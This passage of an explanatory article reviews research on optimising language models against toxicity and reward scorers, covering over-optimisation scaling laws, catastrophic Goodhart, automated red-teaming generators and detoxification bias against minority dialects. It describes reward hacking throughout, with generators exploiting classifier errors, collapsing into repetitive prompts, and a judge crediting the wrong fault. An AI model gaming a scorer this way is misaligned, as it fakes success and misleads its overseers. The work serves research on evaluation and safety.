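The penalty never makes the near-copy rarer than it was at the start, but it keeps the near-copy from dominating long enough for training to do some good. An unchanged copy of the rude sentence had a reward of 0.55, which is 0.30 below the honest rewrite's, so at β = 0.10 the odds of the honest rewrite relative to the copy grow twentyfold. As β falls, the generator first shifts away from plainly bad texts, where the gap in reward is large, and only later from honest rewrites to exploits that score slightly higher. Real training may stop well short of this ideal end point, and GRPO need not reach it at all, because it rescales the rewards within each group.

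### Measuring the rise and fall

To test whether real training follows this pattern, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a model in place of human raters. It was a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons which answers people prefer, with 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of many pairs, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a generator against the proxies.

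They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the generator writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. They measured how far the generator had moved by d = √KL and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: R = d(*a* − *b*·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(*a* − *b*·log d)

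The constant *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly the scorer's errors reduce it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With made-up values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, and the gain is gone at d = 5. Halving *b* would double both the peak's height and its distance. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and falls, but more slowly.

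Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from runs with *n* up to 1,000 and checked it with *n* up to 60,000, so part of the fit was a prediction. They attribute the *b* term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because noise alone would not have made the gold score fall.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* could stay the same for all proxy sizes, while *b* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the generator mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL.

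Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given distance from the original model, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

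Direct alignment methods train a generator on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Generator size may also matter more than Gao and colleagues' tests of two sizes suggested. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with these methods over-optimised less than a 1-billion one.

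Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models to study the effect of data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They also derived an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)})

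K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term containing K matches the early rise with √KL that Gao and colleagues saw. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit.

In the experiments, the best gold score grew slowly, in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. The trend held even when about a third of the labels were wrong, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* and a calculated version of the KL optimum and left training an actual generator to future work, so their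 study does not test the reinforcement learning curve.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also supports using larger scorers. It reports that making reward models that write out their judgement in words bigger improved the gold-judged results, even when the scorer was already larger than the generator. But a scorer's accuracy on familiar data didn't by itself predict how useful it would be for training, and partly trained scorers sometimes did better than fully trained ones.

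### Very large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives another reason a KL penalty can fail. It treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least as fast as some exponential decay, and heavy-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the error has a heavy tail, and the original model writes a text with an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion texts. If a trained generator produces one such text in every thousand, its average reward rises by at least 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it instead produces errors above 10,000 once in ten thousand texts, its average reward again rises by at least 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.002. As the errors get larger and rarer in this way, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The texts are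 no better on average, because nearly all the output is the same as before. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−*t*), either strategy has a KL divergence of about 1.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible with any heavy-tailed reward, no matter how strictly the penalty limits the KL divergence. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart. They also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly find that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a measure too far is useless or harmful.

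The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, though one test with random text was ambiguous. Even so, Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent, so the texts the scorer overrates most tend to be bad. The near-copy fits that explanation, since the abuse the classifier missed is also what makes the text bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

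### Does this apply to a toxicity classifier?

Some of this explanation must apply to other scorers too. The selection arithmetic depends only on the classifier's error rates and the share of abusive text. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty holds for any reward, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on what the reward measures.

Catastrophic Goodhart can't occur, however, if the reward is an ordinary toxicity score, because a score between 0 and 1 can't have an arbitrarily large error. The average score can rise by at most √(KL/2), so an increase of 0.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5. This guarantee doesn't hold if the reward is the classifier's log-odds, which have no upper limit.

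The ceiling does not prevent smaller exploits such as the near-copy, which needed an advantage of only 0.06. GRPO's rescaling also weakens the ceiling's effect. Four rewrites that score 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996 produce the same training signal as four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so training continues to reward score differences that probably mean nothing.

Gao and colleagues' curves are much less certain to carry over, since they were fitted to reward models for general helpfulness. Those models had learned from answers written by the kind of generator they were scoring. A classifier trained on human comments may be scoring text unlike its training data from the first step, so its peak could come earlier. Gao and colleagues' results on size suggest that a large classifier such as Llama Guard would keep tracking harm through more training than a small RoBERTa one. But those two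 classifiers also learned from different labels and cover different harms, so size may not determine which one lasts longer. If the finding about generative reward models holds here, the 95% accuracy of Vidgen and colleagues' final classifier doesn't show that it would make a good reward.

Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their gold model was right by definition. Because toxicity labels hide disagreement among raters, a generator could score perfectly against them and still write text many readers find abusive.

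## What happens when a generator is trained to raise a toxicity score?

In red-teaming and in work on synthetic data, training usually does raise the toxicity score, but the rise can mean quite different things.

Suppose a team trains a generator to write questions that make a chatbot rude, and the share of replies that a toxicity classifier flags rises from 4% to 40%. This increase could have several causes. The chatbot may have a real but narrow fault, such as rudeness about parking, and the generator may now ask only about that. The classifier may wrongly flag harmless replies, such as advice about killing weeds, and the generator may now ask only about gardening. Or the generator's text may have degraded into garbled questions that the chatbot answers with unrelated insults.

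Only scorer errors and degraded text count as reward hacking of the scorer itself. In the parking case, the classifier scores every reply correctly, but the reward didn't account for variety.

### One question, over and over

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The generator and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had deliberately provoked chatbots, scored the replies. It labelled 84.5% of test examples correctly.

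The untrained generator wrote 500,000 questions, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies. The team fine-tuned the generator on the questions that drew flagged replies, then applied reinforcement learning with three strengths of KL penalty. In the table, self-BLEU measures how much a question's wording overlaps with the most similar of 1,000 others, so a higher number means more repetition.

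| Source of questions | Weight of KL penalty | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Three-word runs that are unique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | – | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuned generator | – | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
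| Paid human adversaries | – | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

With the strongest penalty, the generator did about as well as the human adversaries, and its questions were nearly as varied. With the weakest, 42.3% of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The other 22% could account for at most 22 of the 42.3 percentage points, so at least 48% of the offensive replies came from questions containing that word.

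Offensive replies tripled when the penalty's weight fell from 0.40 to 0.30. The reward had the rest of the weight, so this cut the penalty relative to the reward by about a third (from 0.40/0.60 to 0.30/0.70). Such an abrupt change is roughly what the formula for the optimal policy predicts, because the penalty's weight is inside an exponential.

The shape of the reward probably also contributed. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's probability that a reply is offensive. It is about 2.3 when *r* is 0.9 and 6.9 when *r* is 0.999, and it has no upper limit. A question whose replies score 0.999 a third of the time and 0 otherwise gets the same average reward as one whose replies always score 0.9. Once the generator finds a theme that sometimes draws replies scoring close to 1, few other questions can match its average reward.

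The chatbot's fault looks real but fairly mild. In one published example, it chose invisibility as its superpower because that would be useful for spying on people. Questions about becoming invisible were already among the untrained generator's successes, and reinforcement learning made them far more common. However, the 42.3% figure comes from the classifier that supplied the reward, and people might have judged many of the replies acceptable.

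Teaching the chatbot to handle invisibility better might remove much of the 42.3% without fixing its other problems, so for a developer that rate doesn't mean eleven times as many faults as a rate of 3.7%. The untrained generator drew a wider range of offensive replies, including insults to the user, offensive jokes and sexual remarks. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies to its questions, 37 never occurred in the conversations with human adversaries.

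A generator can reach a high rate without this narrowing. Perez and colleagues also prompted a 7-billion-parameter generator, without further training, with examples of earlier questions, favouring those that had worked. Its rate rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, about the same as reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty, and its questions stayed as varied as before. But they became much cruder, and the classifier labelled 36% of the questions themselves offensive, up from 5%.

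### Where the narrowing starts

Generators lose variety in the same way with newer models and algorithms. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter generator against a smaller target model. The only reward was a judge model's yes-or-no verdict on whether each prompt had succeeded. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same task, divided by that distance before training.

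After 12 updates to the generator, this ratio was 0.496 when the target model stayed fixed, so the prompts were about half as far apart as at the start. It was 0.891 when the target model was also being trained to refuse the prompts that had worked. Training the target model apparently delays the narrowing, perhaps because a prompt the generator uses often stops working, but the prompts still narrowed eventually.

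From the first batch, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set. Prompts that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, even against a fixed target. A generator trained to succeed will therefore move towards the groups of similar prompts where successes are concentrated. The size of the training updates explained little of the decline, and prompt length explained only part of it. Tava ran each version with only one random seed and doesn't claim to have isolated one cause.

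The objective alone is enough to produce this behaviour. If one prompt scores an average toxicity of 0.90 and another scores 0.80, a generator that maximises the average should always write the first. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the generator to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, which would split these two 53% to 47%. Novelty rewards, such as the one Hong and colleagues added, can also keep a generator from repeating one prompt.

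### Repetition without toxicity

A generator can be repetitive without having found a fault in the scorer. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to write prompts that would make GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produce toxic text. An existing toxicity classifier, standing in for human raters, labelled 80,000 sentences that GPT-2-xl had written without special prompting, and they trained five new classifiers on those labels. The generator's reward combined the new classifiers' output with a diversity term, which was higher when the embeddings of prompts in the same batch were further apart.

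The stand-in classifier had labeled fewer than 1% of the original sentences toxic. After the generator was trained, the classifier labeled 31% of the target model's completions toxic, averaged over two runs. Without the diversity term, the generator wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and the share of toxic completions was 0%.

Part of the 31% is probably a real weakness in GPT-2-xl. The prompts steered towards sensitive subjects such as gender, sexuality and the police, but they were fairly mild, and the completions were more offensive and more varied than the prompts. The size of the figure is less certain, because the stand-in labelled original sentences as toxic at probabilities as low as 0.1. The reward classifiers were also trained on its labels, so some agreement between them was likely.

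The 0% could have two explanations. The reward classifiers may have overrated the repetitive text, in which case the generator was exploiting their errors. Or training may have broken down before the generator found prompts that earned a high reward. The reward for the repetitive prompts would help show which explanation is right, but Casper and colleagues don't report it.

### False claims that weren't claims

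A classifier can learn a coincidental pattern in its training data. In the conversations that Perez and colleagues used, the human adversary always spoke first, so odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as even-numbered ones. The classifier flagged the generator's opening questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. When the team moved each question to the second turn by putting "Hello" before it, the rate at which questions were flagged fell by the same factor. The generator could not exploit this error to increase its reward, because training rewarded only offensive replies, not offensive questions.

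In another experiment, Casper and colleagues used the same method to try to make text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, state obvious falsehoods. This time the generator did find errors in the scorer that it could exploit. The score measured falsehood instead of toxicity, but toxic text appeared anyway.

The team compared rewards from three sets of classifiers. The first was trained on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. The second was trained on CommonClaim, which the team built from 20,000 sentences written by the target model. People labelled each sentence as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The third was trained on the same sentences with labels from ChatGPT.

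| Training data for the reward classifiers | Marked false before (%) | Marked false after (%) | What the trained generator drew out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 61 | 95 | Toxic text and descriptions of violence, neither true nor false |
| CommonClaim, ChatGPT's labels | 17 | 76 | Toxic text or strings resembling computer code |
| CommonClaim, human labels | 30 | 74 | Political statements, many of them garbled |

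Each percentage comes from the classifiers that supplied the reward. The completions from the CREAK and ChatGPT runs showed no apparent tendency to be false, even though every run succeeded by this measure and CREAK scored highest. The scores of 76% and 74% are almost the same, although one came largely from nonsense and the other from text that at least resembled political misinformation.

CREAK's two labels help explain the failure. A classifier with only the labels "true" and "false" must assign one of them to any text, including insults, fragments and lists of words. Its training data doesn't show which label such text should get. If the classifier labels it "false", the generator gets full reward without producing a claim.

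CommonClaim has a "neither" label for such text, but the label alone wasn't enough, because the ChatGPT-labelled version also had it and still led to code-like nonsense. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the sentences, but its labels were easier to learn. On held-out sentences, classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels correctly identified 63% of the "false" cases and 58% of the "neither" cases, compared with 44% and 19% for those trained on the human labels. A team that chose its reward by those accuracies would probably have picked the ChatGPT version.

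It is less clear how well the human-labelled version worked. Its training data contained hardly any politics. No sentence labelled false mentioned Republicans, and only one mentioned Democrats. Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had generalised and learned that the target model's political statements were often false. It is equally plausible that the generator had found a subject on which the classifiers were unreliable, which would be another case of extremal Goodhart. Nobody rated the final completions for truth, and many of the published samples are too incoherent to be true or false.

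Repetition was a problem here as well. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

### Harmful themes, wrong answer

Text can be clearly toxic and still be useless. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate harmful replies for testing safeguards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO, using a reward model trained on a larger Llama's rankings of harmful answers. The rankings were supposed to reflect coherence as well as toxicity.

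Without further constraints, the generator drifted towards a few stock themes that the reward model scored highly. In one case, the prompt asked for help breaking into somebody's private photo album, and the generator produced repetitive text about computer viruses, phishing and encryption. A toxicity classifier could reasonably flag that reply, but the reply doesn't answer the request, so it is a poor test of whether a safeguard can recognise help with that kind of crime.

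Fang and colleagues blame an overconfident reward model. The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers determines the probability it assigns to the preferred one being better. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%. Ordinary training of the reward model keeps rewarding wider gaps, and relying on a few strongly toxic words may be the easiest way to produce them. The generator can then earn a very high reward by using those words, whatever the prompt.

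Their remedy was to give the reward model no credit for confidence above a limit. They argue that this keeps the model learning about subtler differences between answers. A fixed limit also stops the model from learning more from a pair once it reaches the limit, so the benefit may come mainly from keeping the score gaps small.

A larger Llama model rated the results on scales from 1 to 5. Coherence averaged 2.82 without the limit and 3.24 with it. A composite score, weighted 70% toxicity and 30% coherence, was 2.81 without the limit and 3.00 with it. These figures imply an average toxicity of about 2.81 without the limit and 2.90 with it. Removing the limit apparently reduced coherence without increasing toxicity.

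This pattern fits over-optimisation. The judge had also ranked the pairs used to train the reward model, so its role was much like that of the "gold" model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The generator did worse by the judge's standard when it was trained without restraint on the reward model's approximation of that standard.

But "loss of sense" describes a comparison between the two trained versions. Both scored higher on coherence than the models from earlier stages, including the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because in at least one of their analyses Fang and colleagues defined coherence as making sense while fulfilling the harmful request. A clear refusal can get a low score under that definition.

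A similar decline appeared before any reinforcement learning, when no reward model was involved. While preparing the training data, Fang and colleagues had the model revise its answers four times to make them more harmful. Toxicity rose with each revision. Coherence rose from 2.10 after the first revision to 3.05 after the third, then fell after the fourth as the model added more and more toxic words at the expense of reasoning.

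The paper also reports 43% more diversity with the limit (5.46 versus 3.83), but by its own definitions these values should be about 1 or less. The main coherence result comes from one judge and one family of models. A small panel of experts reportedly saw the same trends, but no numbers were published.

### Counting confirmed faults

Nobody can tell from a high score alone which of these failures has occurred, so somebody has to check the texts. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained a generator to test the safeguards of a financial-services system. When they checked early results by hand, they found that the reward could overstate how often the safeguards had really failed. Sometimes the judge gave credit for the wrong fault. In their made-up example, the goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate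 cake, and the reply instead gives out somebody's email address and phone number. That is a privacy problem, but it doesn't achieve the stated goal.

Liu and colleagues also point out that a scoring error isn't necessarily evidence that the generator learned to exploit it. To show that it did, one would need to see the errors become more common during training.

In the chatbot example, suppose people had confirmed three quarters of the flagged replies as rude before training, so 3% of all replies were really rude and 1% were false alarms. After training, the classifier flags 40%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many replies are really rude. If people still confirm three quarters of the flagged replies, 30% of all replies are really rude, and the next step is to count how many subjects they cover. If people confirm only a tenth, really rude replies have risen only from 3% to 4%, while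 false alarms have gone from 1% to 36%.

A second classifier can catch some of this with less effort. The classifier trained on human labels didn't label the published samples from the CREAK and ChatGPT runs as false. Hong and colleagues compared their toxicity scorer with two other classifiers and with GPT-4 for the same reason. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), two reinforcement learning methods gamed a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier, and switching the reward to Llama Guard reduced the problem.

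## What happens when a generator is trained to lower a toxicity score?

When a generator is rewarded for low toxicity scores instead of high ones, its scores fall, often by more than half, and human ratings suggest that at least some of the drop reflects less toxic text. But the generator can also lower its score by avoiding harmless text that the classifier wrongly rates as toxic, which is disproportionately text about minority groups or in their dialects. Most of the evidence for this side effect dates from 2021 and comes from methods other than reinforcement learning.

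### Rewarding each sentence

The usual reward is one minus the toxicity score, less the KL penalty:

reward = 1 − toxicity(*y*) − β · log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

Here π(*y*) and π₀(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained generator and the original model write text *y*. A single reward for a whole text doesn't show which sentence was rude, so Wu and colleagues also tried calling Perspective after every sentence and rewarding the change that the sentence made:

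reward for sentence *j* = toxicity(sentences 1 to *j* − 1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to *j*)

Suppose the running score is 0.10 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.50 after the third. If an empty text scores 0, the three rewards are −0.10, −0.50 and +0.10. They add up to −0.50, which is 1 less than the whole-text reward of 0.50. This gap is the same for every text, so both methods rank finished texts in the same order. With sentence rewards, the second sentence correctly gets the largest penalty, but the third is rewarded for diluting the insult, even if it adds nothing.

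The generator trained on sentence rewards reached a lower toxicity score in fewer steps than the one trained on whole-text rewards. It also wrote more natural text, with a perplexity of 9.77 against 11.75. Two older methods that steer word choice without retraining the model, GeDi and DExperts, had perplexities above 22. However, sentence rewards need more calls to the scorer. Wu and colleagues had people rate the output of a separate question-answering experiment, but not of this one.

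Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with PPO. They trained their own toxicity classifier for the reward and used Perspective only for testing. They automatically adjusted the weight of the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 18. In the test, they generated 20 continuations per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these maximums fell from 0.64 to 0.17 on toxic prompts and from 0.36 to 0.12 on non-toxic prompts. The share of toxic prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more fell from 70% to 4%.

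Without the KL penalty, the generator's text degenerated into repetition. Four of the five published continuations end by repeating a single word fragment or phrase, such as "with the relationship". The examples contain nothing abusive, so there is no obvious reason for a toxicity classifier to rate them as toxic.

### Where people disagreed with the scores

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested whether human readers also find text less toxic when its toxicity score falls. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at DeepMind and used three methods to lower its toxicity. First, they removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. Second, they filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier scored one below 0.01, and returned the lowest-scoring one if none passed.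 The third method, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state during generation to steer it towards text that a small classifier classifies as non-toxic. None of these methods is reinforcement learning, although the output filter resembles the best-of-*n* sampling that Gao and colleagues studied.

Each percentage below is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings.

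| Version of the model | Toxic prompts (%) | Non-toxic prompts (%) | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87 | 44 | 0.49 |
| Strictest data filter | 41 | 17 | 0.30 |
| Data filter and output filter | 8 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8 | 1 | 0.49 |

The team had at least three annotators judge whether each of 300 continuations per version added toxicity beyond any already in its prompt. The detoxified models rarely wrote high-scoring text, so the team oversampled it and reweighted the averages to correct for this. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. They found it unclear, for instance, whether sarcasm or neutral reporting of a crime should count as toxic.

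Average human ratings fell roughly in line with average Perspective scores. This is good evidence that these methods removed real toxicity, and that scores didn't fall just because the classifier missed more abuse. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Faal and colleagues made this comparison for a generator trained with reinforcement learning, which searches much more extensively for outputs the scorer misjudges.

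The disagreement was at the top of the scale, where people judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless. These samples are small, though. The team aimed to take 45 of each 300 texts from the highest-scoring band, but the combination of all three methods left only three such texts. The correlations also don't fall steadily, since adding PPLM brought the figure back to 0.49.

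Some of the texts that set off false alarms seem plainly harmless. Welbl and colleagues published seven high-scoring texts from the model with both filters, including a beer description and an advertisement for double bass lessons. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato" (a bowing technique) that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern, but those letters may well have raised the score.

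Detoxification can succeed even when most of the texts a classifier still flags as toxic are harmless. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of a model's 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 300 toxic and 95 harmless texts, so 76% of the flags are right. If detoxification cuts the number of toxic texts to 50, it flags only 30 toxic texts and about 100 harmless ones, so 77% of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

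Continuing to train is a problem in this example because most of the remaining reward comes from avoiding the 100 harmless texts. Welbl and colleagues raise the same worry, saying it is unclear whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity or just worsen the side effects.

Cutting a text short can also distort its toxicity score. Many experiments, including Faal and colleagues', stop each continuation after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Welbl and colleagues point out that this can cut off a harmless word partway and leave something that looks like a swear word. For their own human ratings, they used longer texts that ended with a complete sentence.

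### What the model can no longer write

Welbl and colleagues' annotators noticed almost no loss of quality, and their ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt stayed within four percentage points of those for the standard model. But annotators see only the text they are given, so they can't tell which kinds of text a model has stopped producing.

To find that out, researchers measure how well the model predicts text that people wrote. The usual measure is loss, which is higher when the model gave the actual next word a lower probability. Perplexity, measured here on people's text instead of the generator's own, is e raised to the power of the loss.

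The strictest data filter removed 78% of the training documents, although only 0.6% of all the documents had a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. Nearly everything it removed was therefore rated more likely harmless than toxic. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering raised the loss more for text about some groups than others. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. The standard model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). Text about Hispanic Americans nevertheless had the largest rise in loss of all the ethnic groups tested, so filtering introduced a bias that the standard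 model didn't have.

To study dialect, the team used tweets in African-American English and in what researchers call White-aligned English. The standard model was already worse at predicting the African-American English tweets (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, against 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets.

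The team also used these tweets as prompts. According to Perspective, the filtered model still produced at least one toxic continuation for 22% of the African-American prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error for samples of 100 texts. At least some of the gap in Perspective's scores probably came from the classifier's bias.

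Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger effects with a medium-sized GPT-2. They measured its perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English, White-aligned versions of the same tweets, and non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities. Detoxifying the model with PPLM multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the White-aligned ones. This ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased the strength of GeDi, another detoxification method.

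A ratio of 400 means that the model has practically lost the dialect, but this happened only at an extreme setting. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the general decline arose because they built their detoxifiers from online comments and tested them on tweets.

They also had crowdworkers compare continuations from detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The workers found all the detoxified models less toxic but their text worse, especially after African-American prompts, when every method tended to change the subject. For staying on topic, workers preferred GeDi's text half as often after African-American prompts as after White-aligned ones. The workers noticed a loss of quality that Welbl and colleagues' annotators had not, perhaps because the workers compared two texts side by side and half of their prompts were in the affected dialect.

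Loss can also miss a bias completely. Suppose an output filter rejects nearly all text about female actors and lets each such text through with probability ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss per token of a text with *n* tokens can rise by at most

−(1/*n*) · ln ε

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 18.4/100, or about 0.18. The filtered model would almost never write about these women, yet its loss on such text would rise by only about 5% from 3.4. A small rise in loss for one group therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large rise is evidence of it.

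### Why avoiding a word pays

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the classifiers' training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often misread it as toxic. Words for minority groups, by contrast, appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones because much real abuse targets those groups. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the dialect or the words themselves as signs of abuse.

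A generator trained on the classifier's score is therefore rewarded for avoiding both. Suppose a sentence about a wedding scores 0.05, and an equally harmless version that mentions that the couple are gay scores 0.35. The second version's reward is 0.30 lower. Even with a KL penalty weight of 0.10, the formula for the optimal policy lowers its odds by a factor of exp(0.30/0.10), or about 20. If the original model mentioned the couple's sexuality in one in ten such sentences, the trained model would do so in about one in 180. In polite rewriting, a similarity reward provides some incentive to keep the word, but open-ended writing usually has no such reward.

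The identity words in Welbl and colleagues' results fit this account. In the standard model, 0.7% of all continuations mentioned the word "gay", but 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5 did. After the strictest data filter, 30.2% of high-scoring continuations mentioned it. One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged 34% of them toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. So some of the scores were right, and a generator that avoided the word would produce less real abuse as well as fewer harmless mentions.

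Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with several techniques, so they blame the biased labels rather than any one method. Reinforcement learning therefore probably has the same side effect, but they didn't test it. They also cite Microsoft's Zo, a deployed chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Lowering the score without training

Newer methods can optimise against a toxicity score without changing the model at all. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, change the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. Their procedure, TIDE, adds small random changes to these numbers, lets the model write a continuation for each changed version, and scores the results with Perspective. It then estimates which direction would raise the score:

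*g* = (1/*N*) × Σ [(*s*(*X* + μ*Uᵢ*) − *s*(*X*))/μ] × *Uᵢ*

*X* is the current set of embeddings, *Uᵢ* is a random change, μ sets its size, and *s* is the toxicity score of the resulting text. If one change raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80 and another lowers it to 0.55, the procedure moves away from the first and towards the second. It repeats this until the score drops below 0.5, and it limits how far the embeddings can drift. In the experiments, *N* was only 8 or 16, and the changed embeddings still decoded word for word to the original prompt.

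On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, TIDE reduced the average highest toxicity score among three GPT-2 Large continuations from 0.59 to 0.16, while perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. The share of prompts with any continuation scoring above 0.5 fell from 64% to 0.3%. This second drop is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE continues until the Perspective score is below 0.5, and the evaluation uses the same scorer and threshold.

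Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. They compared TIDE with RAD, a method that uses a trained reward model to guide each word choice, at a setting with similar perplexity. For GPT-2 Large, TIDE's toxicity score was 0.053 lower than RAD's on Perspective (0.156 against 0.209), but only 0.007 lower on Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121). The two scales may not match exactly, but some of TIDE's advantage on Perspective probably came from optimising against the same scorer used to evaluate it. For the newer Qwen3-4B, TIDE still scored much lower than RAD on Detoxify (0.091 against 0.237).

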